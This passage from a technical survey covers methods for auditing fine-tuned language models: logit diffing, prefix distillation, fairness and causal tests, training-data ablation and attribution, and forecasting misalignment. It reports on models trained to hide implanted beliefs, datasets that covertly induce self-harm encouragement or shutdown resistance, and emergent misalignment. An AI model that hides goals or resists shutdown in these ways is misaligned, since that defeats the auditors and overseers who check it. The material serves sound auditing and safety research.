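An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can look directly for what changed. Sampled answers show only the words a model happened to choose, whereas its probabilities also reveal small shifts in words it did not choose. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. For a token v after some text x, the change is

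Δ(v, x) = logit after fine-tuning − logit before fine-tuning

Diff Mining resembles the log-probability contrast, but compares two models instead of one model with and without an instruction. By default, it runs both models over the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists and reports the 100 most frequent.

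If fine-tuning had changed the logits at random, each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary would appear in about 23 of the 30,000 lists. A token that appears in thousands of them is a strong clue, even if the model never produces it in response to ordinary prompts.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. The results contained signs of at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" was among the top ten tokens, which matched the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The results also depended on the choice of text. Spanish or multilingual text produced words for colours, which matched a belief about Spanish answers that mention a colour.

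This is impressive for a method that needs no guesses about the behaviour, but "at least a third" overstates how much an auditor would learn from the tokens alone. Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens against the list of 52 beliefs. They counted "math" as a match for the belief that reward models favour answers that reassure users that maths can be difficult. An auditor without the list would have learned only that the training had something to do with maths. The method is better at suggesting topics for targeted tests than at identifying preferences.

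The false beliefs were also explicit, so words such as "chocolate" presumably appeared in the training text. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) tested preferences that no training text stated. They instructed one copy of Llama 3.2 3B to favour owls or the soft drink Fanta, then trained another copy to match the first copy's probabilities on unrelated text. They stopped training when the second copy favoured owls or Fanta if asked about animals or drinks but almost never mentioned them otherwise.

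Their method makes such a preference more obvious before anyone looks for it. The auditor freezes the weights of the model from before fine-tuning and adds a short adjustable prefix, much like the vectors that SALVE places where the system prompt would go. The auditor then trains the prefix on 5,000 ordinary instructions until the old model imitates the suspect one as closely as it can. The prefix is too small to copy every change that fine-tuning made, so it picks up the strongest consistent one, which in these experiments was the preference. It loses many of the scattered changes that had kept the preference out of unrelated answers. As a result, the old model with the prefix brings up owls or Fanta much more readily than the suspect model did.

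The table shows the percentage of sessions in which Petri identified the preference. For comparison, Talaei and colleagues also imitated the suspect model with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, both of which can copy more of its behaviour.

| Model and preference | Suspect model | Short prefix | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, owls | 37 | 70 | 10 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Fanta | 33 | 100 | 47 | 47 |
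| Qwen3 4B, owls | 12 | 40 | 7 | 23 |
| Qwen3 4B, Fanta | 8 | 47 | 7 | 3 |

The short prefix did best in every row. The AuditBench agent also did better on Fanta, from 17% to 67%, but its improvement on owls, from 13% to 30%, could be due to chance, since each figure comes from 30 sessions. The researchers had told Petri to look for unjustified preferences, which probably helped because its default scenarios target other kinds of misbehaviour.

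The method also worked when the original instruction described the owl or the drink without naming it, so it doesn't depend on a particular word in that instruction. After Talaei and colleagues further trained the Llama model that preferred owls on mathematics problems, Petri still identified the preference in 28 of 30 sessions with the prefix.

These preferences may have suited the method unusually well, because an instruction at the start of a prompt created them and the prefix acts on the model in much the same way. Talaei and colleagues expect weaker results for preferences that involve many separate changes, such as political framing or demographic stereotypes. The auditor also needs the earlier model and the suspect model's probabilities, which companies that offer only a chat interface don't normally provide.

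The effect also varied with prefix length, peaking at 16 tokens among prefixes of 4 to 64. Talaei and colleagues recommend trying several lengths and reporting the strongest signal, which gives a false positive several chances to appear. An auditor who does this should repeat the same steps on a harmlessly fine-tuned model and check how often Petri reports a preference in that model.

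## Establishing that a proxy caused the preference

An auditor who finds a proxy in the training data and a matching habit in the trained model still doesn't know whether the proxy caused the habit. Tülu 3's coding data is full of words like "elucidate", and the model sometimes answers formally worded questions with unrequested code. But formal prompts may also be longer, and the model may be responding to their length. In that case, formal prompts would still get more code than plain ones, and replacing every formal word in the training data would not change that. Or the model may already have written too much code before fine-tuning.

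Experiments can separate these explanations. Fairness researchers have worked out definitions of what such an experiment has to show.

### Association and influence

Datta and colleagues apply their definition of proxy use to the steps inside a program as well as to its inputs. They split the program into a part that calculates an intermediate result and a part that turns this result into a decision. The program has proxy use if the intermediate result is associated with the protected attribute and influences the decision.

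They measure association by mutual information, on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure influence, they replace one person's intermediate result with another randomly chosen person's, keep everything else the same, and calculate how often the decision changes.

Suppose a town has four postcodes of equal size. Everyone in W1 and W2 is white, everyone in B1 and B2 is Black, and half the people in each postcode have a high income. Three banks each calculate a yes-or-no value m from the postcode.

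| m is "yes" if the postcode is | The bank approves the loan if | Association of m with race | Influence of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 or B2 | Income is high, whatever m is | 1 | 0 |
| W1 or B1 | m is "yes" | 0 | 0.5 |
| W1 or W2 | m is "yes" and income is high | 1 | 0.25 |

The first bank calculates each applicant's race and then ignores it. The second bank relies on postcodes, but its choice of postcodes is unrelated to race. Only the third bank has proxy use. The proxy's influence is 0.25 because a random person's m differs from the applicant's half the time, and the difference changes the decision only for the half of applicants with high incomes.

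Real proxies are rarely this clear, so Datta and colleagues set a minimum for each measure. In one test, they deleted gender from the Adult census data and trained a decision tree to predict income. The tree first split people by their relationship to the householder, which reveals the gender of husbands and wives and strongly influenced the prediction.

The method requires access to the program and a way to divide it into steps. As Datta and colleagues acknowledge, it can also miss a proxy made up of many separate parts that each have a weak influence. An unstated preference in a language model may well take that form.

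### Linear models and justified proxies

Scattered proxies are easier to find in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

Ŷ = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, search every combination of the form

P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ

where each α is between 0 and 1, so that a combination can include all, part or none of each term. The association of P with the attribute is their squared correlation, and its influence is the variance of P divided by the variance of Ŷ.

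The search can find a proxy that no single input would reveal. Let the protected attribute Z have variance 1, and let N be unrelated noise with variance 4. Suppose a model adds three inputs: X₁ = Z + N, X₂ = Z − N, and an unrelated X₃ with variance 12. X₁ and X₂ each have an association of 0.2 with Z. When the model adds them, the noise cancels and leaves 2Z, which has an association of 1 with Z. The pair's influence is 4/16, or 0.25.

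Yeom and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model they trained to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities. A combination of 58 of its 90 inputs had an association of 0.85 with the communities' racial make-up and an influence of 0.34. The strongest single input had an association of 0.73.

A company can sometimes justify a disparate impact as a business necessity, so Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt one input. A proxy is also exempt if it stops being a proxy when the auditor removes that input from it, and if it is not much more strongly associated with the attribute than the input is. Without the second condition, a far stronger proxy that combined the exempt input with others could also be exempt.

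They tried this on an approximation of the Chicago police's model for predicting who would be involved in a shooting. With gang membership exempt, every remaining proxy for race had an association below 0.033. Without the exemption, some proxies reached 0.06, but they had almost no influence on the model's predictions. Whether gang membership should be exempt can't be decided mathematically.

Auditors' regressions on preference data also add up weighted features, so auditors could use the same search to look for a combination of style features that acts as a proxy for which model wrote an answer. They could exempt a feature that should count, such as accuracy. But any proxy they found would be in their own regression, and the reward model might not use it.

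### Drawing the causal graph

Yeom and colleagues treat any association with the attribute as suspect. A causal graph makes finer distinctions by showing which variables affect which others.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. One example is an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of a certain racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. The causal graph has arrows from group to car colour, from aggressiveness to car colour, and from aggressiveness to accidents.

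Suppose a driver's liking for red cars equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to the group. The test for a group member with a liking of 3 has three steps:

1. Work out what the data doesn't show. This driver's aggressiveness must be 2.
2. Change the group and leave the aggressiveness at 2.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on the group. The driver's liking for red cars falls to 2.

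An insurer that bases its price on car colour would charge this driver less in the imagined world, so its price is unfair. An insurer that first subtracts 1 from every group member's score would charge the same in both worlds. To be fair in this sense, the insurer has to use the protected attribute rather than delete its column.

Sometimes only part of an attribute's effect is unfair. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) use the case of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men because they more often applied to departments with low admission rates. In their causal graph, one path runs from sex to department to admission, and another runs directly from sex to admission. They count only the direct path as unfair.

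Suppose one department admits 20% of applicants and another admits 60%. If three quarters of women and one quarter of men apply to the stricter department, 30% of women and 50% of men get in, even though each department treats them equally. If both departments also lower women's chances by 5 percentage points, the gap grows from 20 points to 25, with 20 coming through the choice of department and 5 directly from sex.

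The tests differ in how much the auditor has to know:

| Test | What the auditor has to know |
|---|---|
| Proxy use | The steps of the program and each person's attribute |
| Counterfactual fairness | The causal graph and the equations behind its arrows |
| Path-specific fairness | The same, plus which paths are acceptable |

Even a correct graph may not be enough if the auditor lacks data on one of its variables. If an unrecorded variable affected both the choice of department and the chance of admission, simple methods such as regression could not separate the two paths.

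Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, raise two further objections. It is unclear what it would mean to change a person's race while keeping that person the same, so researchers sometimes change only how others perceive it, for example by changing the name on a job application. They also prove that when a rule enforces these definitions, there is almost always another rule that people with any of a broad range of reasonable goals would all prefer. In college admissions, for instance, enforcing the definitions could lower both the number of students who graduate and diversity. This is a good reason not to adopt the definitions as targets, but they can still help an auditor find what caused a disparity.

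Training data from a language model is easier to study than race in one respect, because an auditor can remove the teacher's instruction and train a second student, as Gisler and colleagues did with their dolphin-loving model. But to find out which feature of the paraphrases carried the preference, the auditor has to change the features themselves.

### Changing the prompt

An auditor who suspects that a cue triggers a behaviour can test this directly by adding the cue to prompts that lack it. For example, Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to mathematics questions and found that Tülu 3 then used sympy more often, even though it doesn't have that tool.

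The questions came from a separate collection, MetaMathQA, and the edit only put dollar signs around the numbers and added a formatting command. The habit had persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

Because both versions contain the same questions, differences in subject or difficulty can't explain the result. But the experiment doesn't show where Tülu 3 learned the habit. Perhaps many models are more likely to use code when they see LaTeX.

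Tülu 3's training data contains tasks, with headings such as "Context:", in which the model extracts information from a text and gives a short answer. In a second experiment, Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logical reasoning questions into this format without asking for short answers. Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average, often skipping its reasoning altogether, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a comparison model with different training, changed very little.

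The format is therefore not inherently confusing. But Qwen2 differs from Tülu 3 in many ways besides this dataset, so a copy of Tülu 3 trained without the extraction tasks would be a better control.

### Changing the training data

Testing such a copy is called an ablation, and Murray and colleagues ran one for a different habit. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 wrongly replied that he didn't. Its training data includes CoCoNot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of these prompts ask when someone invented a thing they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers correct the mistake. These examples make up less than 0.03% of the training data.

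Murray and colleagues trained a series of models, varying both the number of false-invention examples in the training data and the number of added examples in which the user asks about a true invention and the assistant simply answers. They then measured how often each model rejected true inventions.

Removing false-invention examples reduced these rejections, and so did adding true ones. In every case, the model still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, so it hadn't started accepting claims indiscriminately. Leaving out CoCoNot also lowered the rate of mistaken rejections, which suggests that a general tendency to contradict users had made this specific habit worse.

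The result from adding examples is especially informative because the additions left the 250 rebuttals in place and only weakened the link between the form of the question and the answer "did not invent". The model's habit weakened too, as one would expect if it had learned that link. Adding examples is also a possible way to correct the habit.

Murray and colleagues used an even cleaner edit to explain why Tülu 3 ends some mathematics answers with "I hope it is correct". They deleted the phrase from the training answers but kept the problems and the rest of each answer. Models that never saw the phrase in fine-tuning never used it, so it didn't come from pretraining. When the researchers mixed answers with and without the phrase, how often the model used it depended on the mix.

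Both experiments repeated only the fine-tuning stage. In Tülu 3, later training strengthened some habits and weakened others, with no clear pattern, so an ablation at one stage can't show how strong a habit will be in the finished model.

A set of examples may have contributed to a behaviour even if removing it changes nothing. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) illustrates this with a function in which training data comes in four groups, and a behaviour appears if the model has seen group 1 or 2, and also group 3 or 4. Removing any one group has no effect because another can replace it, but removing groups 1 and 2 together eliminates the behaviour.

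Something similar may have happened with OLMo 3, which was still sycophantic when trained without the most suspicious preference pairs. An auditor should therefore also train a model on the suspected data alone. In OLMo 3's case, this did produce the sycophancy.

Removing data can also change a model simply because less data remains. A fair test compares the model with others whose training data had the same number of randomly chosen examples removed, and repeats the training with different random seeds.

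### Estimating the effect of removal without retraining

Data attribution methods give each training example a score that estimates how a behaviour would change if that example were removed. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, explain that an exact solution would require retraining on every possible subset of the data. Twenty examples have more than a million subsets. Practical methods estimate the effect of removing each example separately and assume that the effect of removing several is the sum of their separate effects. That assumption fails for the four groups above, where every separate effect is zero.

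MAGIC, the most precise method that Quirke and colleagues tested, calculates how a small change in an example's weight would have carried through the entire training run. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and assumes that nothing changes within each one. Influence functions, such as EK-FAC and TrackStar, use only one saved version of the model.

To compare the methods, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old language model, and retrained it 400 times on different subsets of the data. They added up the attribution scores for each subset and checked whether the totals ranked the retrained models correctly. On this test, a score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

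| Method | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

Randomness in training can make an attribution method look worse than it is. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for the size of this effect:

measured agreement = true agreement / √(1 + λ/R)

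R is the number of times the auditor retrains on each subset, and λ is the ratio of the variation caused by random seeds to the variation caused by the data. With one retraining per subset, a perfect method would score only 0.85 for GPT-2 on a similar text dataset, where λ was 0.39, and 0.48 for an image classifier, where λ was 3.43. Noise at the GPT-2 level would explain little of the gap in the table, since correcting for it would raise EK-FAC only from 0.26 to about 0.30.

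There is also little agreement between methods based on gradients, internal states and surface similarity, as Schoenegger and Roth (2026) found in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), redundant data lowers the accuracy of attribution. This is a serious problem for auditors, because proxies in text are often redundant.

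Attribution can still identify influential data. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to score the tokens in a dataset for a 7-billion-parameter model, then removed the 10% that contributed most to its biosecurity knowledge and retrained the model. Its loss on biosecurity questions, a measure of error, rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed.

Quirke and colleagues describe a method for auditing unstated preferences, which have no single correct answer to score. The auditor samples several answers to a prompt, has a language model rate how strongly each shows the behaviour, and traces those ratings back to the training data. Jaburi and colleagues applied this method to a model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. Filtering out the data they identified reduced the misalignment at least as much as filtering with a leading harmful-content classifier.

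In both cases, the proof came from retraining. The accuracy scores in the table come from predicting ordinary text, and attribution may be less accurate for a preference that appears in prompts unrelated to the training data. It makes sense to use attribution to choose which examples to remove, then base the conclusion on the results of retraining without them.

### How much reliance the evidence warrants

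Even when an experiment proves that a model uses a proxy, that use may be justified. A patient's occupation can reveal race, but it can also indicate exposure to harmful dust. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) compared how much four language models relied on such information with how much they should have.

Wu and Xiao showed each model pairs of simulated patients and asked which should have priority. In the main comparison, twelve numbers described each patient. Eight of these always helped predict medical risk. The other four were proxies, whose values shifted with a group that the prompt never mentioned. Because Wu and Xiao generated the data, they could decide whether the proxies predicted risk. The models also saw 80 other patients with their risk scores, from which they could learn which numbers predicted risk.

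To measure reliance, Wu and Xiao replaced one patient's proxies with the values that patient would have had in the other group. They left the other numbers and the second patient unchanged. If a model chose the first patient 60% of the time with one set of proxies and 40% with the other, its reliance was 20 percentage points. This is a path-specific test, and they could run it exactly because they had written the equations themselves.

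For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian linear regression to the same 80 examples and tested it with the same replacements. Its reliance on the proxy shows how much reliance the examples warrant. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in percentage points.

| What the proxies predicted | Model's reliance | Warranted reliance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 0 | +24 |
| About a third of the variation in risk | 21 | 23 | −2 |

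An audit that only checks whether the answer changes would record 24 and 21 and treat the two cases as similar. But the model is responding to meaningless information in the first case, while in the second it relies on the proxies about as much as it should. To distinguish the cases, an auditor also has to know what the proxies predict about the patients.

The close match in the second row is probably a coincidence. Wu and Xiao raised the proxies' predictive value in steps, and the models' reliance on them barely changed. Across three of the models, a 10-point rise in warranted reliance came with a rise of only about half a point in actual reliance. When the proxies predicted nothing, all four models still relied on them by 21 to 29 points.

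The models relied on the proxy partly because of how its numbers looked. Wu and Xiao replaced the proxy values with ordered labels ("level 1" to "level 4") or arbitrary two-letter codes that carried the same information. With worthless proxies, Claude Sonnet 4.5's reliance was 8.6 points for the levels and −1.5 for the codes. The other three models differed in the same direction, though DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance. The models seem to treat a higher level as a sign of greater need, even when the examples give no reason to.

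Accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. In one comparison, the four models' reliance differed by as much as 16.7 points, while their accuracy differed by about two. The regression is a demanding standard, however, because Wu and Xiao gave the regression the form of the relationship and the amount of noise, both of which the language models had to infer.

A habit learned in training needs a similar reference, which should come from what users want rather than from the training data. In Tülu 3's data, most prompts containing "elucidate" belong to the coding dataset, so a model that associates the word with code has learned the data correctly. The association causes mistakes only when users write formally about something other than code. Suppose rewording questions formally raises the share of answers with code from 12% to 32%, but users who write formally want code only 3 points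 more often. Then 17 points of the 20-point increase are unwarranted.

The comparison is simpler for a preference such as a love of dolphins. Nothing in a question about favourite animals justifies a shift towards dolphins, so the whole shift is excess.

### Why text is harder to experiment on

These methods work best when people agree on the causal graph, and there is no such agreement for text. Suppose the posts on a hostile forum are mostly about politics. If hostile people choose to write about politics, an auditor who compares only posts on the same topic removes part of hostility's effect. If politics makes ordinary people hostile, an auditor who ignores topic may attribute an effect of the topic to hostility. An auditor usually can't tell from the text alone which explanation is right.

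Kusner and colleagues suggest using only variables that the protected attribute doesn't affect, which avoids most of the equations. In text, a writer's attitude could affect the choice of topic, wording, length and even punctuation, so this rule might leave no variables to use.

Changing just one feature of a text is also hard. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 the same sum in dozens of ways, 20 times each. It wrongly answered "no" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and never to "Is (2+5)=7?". It also answered "no" every time when the question began with "Is it correct that", but never when it began with "Is it true that". They found no clear pattern. An auditor who added brackets while testing another change could easily attribute the brackets' effect to that change.

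Wu and Xiao had the same problem with their field names. When they gave the proxies names related to neighbourhoods and jobs instead of medical tests, Sonnet's reliance on them fell by 20.7 points in prompts without examples. But the new names also changed what the numbers meant. One was "community health index", and a high value on such an index suggests that a patient needs less help, so the drop isn't clear evidence that Sonnet was being cautious about social information.

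An auditor can reduce the problem by making several different edits that have only the suspected feature in common. To test formal wording, for example, one set of edits could replace single words and another could rewrite whole sentences at the same length. A third set should change as much text without changing its formality, to measure how much the model reacts to any rewriting. The same precautions apply to edits of the training data. If a language model rewrites the data, the new text can carry that model's traits, as the dolphin paraphrases did, so the same model should also rewrite the control data.

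## Whether the methods scale to full training sets

Retraining can confirm that a proxy caused a preference, but it is practical only for a short list of suspected proxies. Drawing up that list is harder for a full training set, which may have a million examples in fine-tuning and hundreds of billions of words in pretraining. There are far more features to test, each test takes more computing, and a source that contains an unwanted attitude may make up only a tiny share of the text.

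### False alarms from 200,000 tests

Murray and colleagues sorted the features of Tülu 3's prompts into 25,000 clusters. An auditor who tests each cluster for an association with eight attitudes runs 200,000 tests. Even if no cluster is associated with any attitude, about 10,000 of those tests will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A result then counts only if chance would produce it at most once in four million tests, so it must lie at least 5.2 standard deviations from the expected value instead of 2. This prevents almost all false alarms but misses most weak signals.

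Suppose 10% of a million examples come from sources with a certain attitude, and a phrase appears in 10,000 examples. If the phrase and the attitude are unrelated, about 1,000 of those 10,000 should come from such sources, with a standard deviation of 30. If the true rate is 10.9%, the expected number is 1,090, which is three standard deviations above 1,000. An uncorrected test would detect this difference 84% of the time, and a corrected one only 2% of the time. For the corrected test to reach 84%, the phrase would have to appear in about 43,000 examples.

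The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the share of false alarms among the results it flags. The table assumes that 1,000 of the 200,000 associations are real and that each is as strong as the one in the example.

| Rule | Real associations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% level, no correction | 840 | 9,950 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% false | 205 | 23 |
| Bonferroni | 19 | Almost always none |

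Benjamini–Hochberg makes the most sense for a list of candidates, because later experiments can rule out the 23 false positives. It still misses four fifths of the real associations.

Common features cause the opposite problem. Suppose a feature appears in half of the million examples, and the attitude appears in 10.3% of that half and 9.7% of the other. The gap is ten standard deviations from what chance would produce, yet the Bayes factor is only 1.03. In a dataset this large, almost any difference between two websites or two contractors will be statistically significant, so the auditor also has to set a minimum strength for the association.

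Averaging a score over the whole dataset avoids most of these tests. The log-probability contrast gives one average per attitude, so eight attitudes need only eight tests. To be significant after correction, an average has to be only 2.7 standard deviations from zero. Averaging also combines signals that are too weak to detect separately, although it can't show which feature carries them.

### Combinations of features

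A proxy may consist of several features that reveal little on their own. A set of 25,000 features contains about 312 million pairs and 2.6 trillion triples. Testing every pair against eight attitudes would take 2.5 billion tests and produce about 125 million false alarms at the 5% level.

Correcting for the number of tests raises the Bonferroni threshold only moderately, from 5.2 standard deviations for single features to 6.7 for pairs and 7.9 for triples. The bigger difficulty is that most combinations are too rare to test. Murray and colleagues' tool, TURF, gives each prompt ten descriptions, which form 45 pairs and 120 triples. Across 940,000 prompts, pairs occur about 42 million times in total, so at least 86% of the possible pairs never occur. More than 99.99% of the possible triples never occur.

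Even the combinations that do occur are often rare. If two unrelated features each appear in 1% of a million examples, they appear together in about 100. If 10% of all examples have the attitude, at least 35 of those 100 would need to have it for the pair to pass the correction, a Bayes factor of almost 5. Three such features would appear together about once, and one example can't establish a pattern. An auditor can therefore hope to find combinations of fairly common features that are strongly linked to the attitude, but not weakly linked or rare ones. A classifier that reads whole documents doesn't need a list of combinations, but it has just as few examples to learn from.

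### The cost in computing time

*Tulu 3* (2024) reports that fine-tuning its 8-billion-parameter model took 6 hours on 32 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model took 50 hours on 64 GPUs, or 3,200 GPU-hours. Each run went through the data twice.

These figures also give a rough upper limit on the compute needed to score the data. Training on an example takes a forward pass, in which the model calculates its predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates the gradients. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, report that a backward pass normally takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. Training on the data twice therefore takes about as much compute as six forward passes over it, so one forward pass with the smaller model should take at most 32 GPU-hours. The log-probability contrast needs nine passes for eight attitudes, or up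 to 288 GPU-hours.

Scoring every example could cost more than training the model. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model will acquire one of the eight attitudes might do better to train it and ask it. Scoring a random sample is much cheaper and is often enough to estimate an average. Scoring every example is worthwhile when the auditor needs to find the ones responsible for an attitude.

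Retraining without each of the 25,000 clusters in turn would take 4.8 million GPU-hours, or 17 years on the same 32 GPUs. Testing only ten suspected clusters is manageable. With three runs for each removal and three more for a random removal of the same size, the auditor would need 60 runs, which would take 15 days.

Data attribution is meant to estimate the effect of removing examples without retraining, but the gradients it uses take up a great deal of space. A full gradient has one number for every weight in the model, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes per example, or 15 petabytes for Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses each layer's gradient into a small grid of numbers, then stores only a column and a row whose product approximates the grid. For a 32 by 32 grid, this replaces 1,024 numbers with 64.

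The compression also saves time. When Li and colleagues traced 1,000 texts back to 233,000 training examples for GPT-2, an earlier method took 211 seconds and spent 96% of that time loading stored gradients. Storing columns and rows cut the total to 11 seconds, and a further approximation cut it to 7. Li and colleagues have also applied the method to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

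Reddy and colleagues simplified the method further by calculating gradients only for the last four blocks of layers. They processed all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3 in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

For pretraining, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 25,147 GPU-hours for one training phase on 974 billion tokens, not counting discarded runs. One forward pass over the same text would take about a third of that. The table compares GPU-hours across different models and kinds of GPU, so only the rough sizes are meaningful.

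| | Tülu 3's fine-tuning data | 974 billion tokens of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | Up to 32 | 8,400 |
| Log-probability contrast for eight attitudes | Up to 288 | 75,000 |
| Attribution through the last four blocks | 8 | Somewhat over 8,400 |
| One retraining | 192 | 25,000 |
| One retraining for each of 25,000 clusters | 4.8 million | 630 million |

### Whether fast attribution finds the right examples

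Reddy and colleagues tested their method on 6,000 of Betley and colleagues' insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They asked non-coding questions of models that had become misaligned after training on the insecure code, and kept the clearly harmful answers. They then scored each code example by how closely its gradient resembled the gradients of those answers. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% for a Mistral model, where chance is 50%.

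This result is notable because the code has no visible connection to the harmful answers, but an auditor of a large dataset would still flag many harmless examples. Suppose the 6,000 insecure examples are part of a million, the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor flags everything above a cutoff that only 1% of harmless examples exceed. The auditor would flag about 9,940 harmless examples. The auditor would also flag about 1,330 insecure examples with the accuracy found for Mistral, but only about 150 with the accuracy found for Qwen. In either case, at least 88% of the flagged examples would be harmless.

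The method also needs harmful answers for comparison. Reddy and colleagues took these answers from models that were already misaligned, so the test shows that gradients can help explain a known problem but doesn't show that they can predict one.

Other checks of attribution are small or inconclusive. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which presents a software library for attribution, compares the scores of 50 training sequences with the measured effects of changing them. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, ranking documents by the words they share with a query beats gradient-based attribution on some benchmarks and loses on others. Benchmarks where word matching works well are a poor guide to finding the data behind an unstated preference, because that data may not share any distinctive words with the answers it affects.

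### Predicting the effect by reading the data

Ye and colleagues provide the best direct test of whether people or models can read a dataset and predict its effect. Each of their 6,575 small datasets makes a model more likely to show one of eight target behaviours, often without looking suspicious. One begins with questions about a beef stew, a faulty printer and the architects of the Hagia Sophia. A model trained on it showed some sign of encouraging self-harm in 5 of 80 test answers.

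They asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read datasets and choose which of the eight listed behaviours each would induce. Participants saw ten examples at first and could open all 150. To check attention, they included one dataset that displayed its behaviour openly, and excluded the four participants who got it wrong. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets, taking a median of 2.6 minutes per prediction.

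Ye and colleagues scored the predictions in two ways:

| What counts as correct | Chance | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target behaviour only | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |
| Any of the eight behaviours that the dataset induced | 50% | 63% | 86% |

The researchers had planned to use only the stricter scoring, under which a random guess is right one time in eight, but found that many datasets had more than one effect. They trained two new models on each of the 64 datasets, tested both for all eight behaviours, and counted a behaviour as induced if it appeared in both. Every dataset induced at least one behaviour besides its target. When any induced behaviour counted as a correct answer, a random guess was right about half the time on average.

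The stricter scoring counts a prediction as wrong if it names a real effect that nobody had aimed for. The more lenient scoring rewards the popular guess that the model will resist being shut down. Training on 43 of the 64 datasets had that effect, so someone who gave that answer every time, without reading anything, would score 67% and beat the researchers. The same answer also earned GPT-5.6 Sol credit in 44 of the 82 trials in which it missed the target.

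The researchers beat chance by 8 points under one scoring and 13 under the other, with 95% intervals about 14 points wide, so they could probably see something in the data, but not much. The model was far ahead under both scorings, so its lead doesn't depend on the popular answer. Some of that lead may come from reading more, since the model saw every example and the researchers opened the full dataset in only 35% of trials. Ye and colleagues chose the 64 datasets to cover a range of difficulty, so the percentages don't describe the whole collection.

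### Whether the effects carry over to other models

Ye and colleagues built all the datasets by testing them on Qwen3-1.7B. They then fine-tuned two small Llama models and three larger Qwen3 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. Seventy-two percent of the datasets raised their target behaviour in all five models. The share ranged from 85% for speaking like someone from the nineteenth century to 55% for encouraging drink-driving.

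This is encouraging for audits, because an effect that appears in many models must depend largely on the data. But the effects carried over less often when the target was hardest to identify from the data. Of the datasets whose target all three auditing models had identified, 84% affected all five models, compared with 53% of those whose target none had identified.

The 72% may also be too high. A dataset passed if the trained model scored above the interval around its own base rate, but Ye and colleagues later found that fine-tuning on ordinary data was enough to pass this test for some behaviours. For an extended collection with 18 behaviours, they therefore also required the trained model to beat the average of 40 models trained on random samples of Tülu 3's data by three standard deviations.

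Some effects disappear when the training is repeated. Ye and colleagues retrained Qwen3-1.7B on 540 datasets from the extended collection, and only 66% passed the stricter rule again. They point out that the datasets that failed mostly had low original scores, but their median was only slightly lower, at 0.089 against 0.103 for those that passed. Selecting datasets by a single noisy run will let in some that passed by chance.

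### Training a model to forecast misalignment

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. They give a forecaster a dataset, a model and a type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy, and ask how likely fine-tuning is to make the failure more common. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure. To find the right answers, they fine-tuned the models and tested them on 200 multiple-choice questions for each type of failure. Every multiple-choice question had one misaligned option. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the change they would expect from harmless data.

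Chen, Lee and colleagues tested forecasters on the five most capable models and on datasets not used to train the forecasters. The score is the probability that a case in which the failure increased gets a higher forecast than one in which it didn't, so 0.5 is chance. Leading language models did little better than chance, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65. An open model that the team trained on past outcomes reached 0.68.

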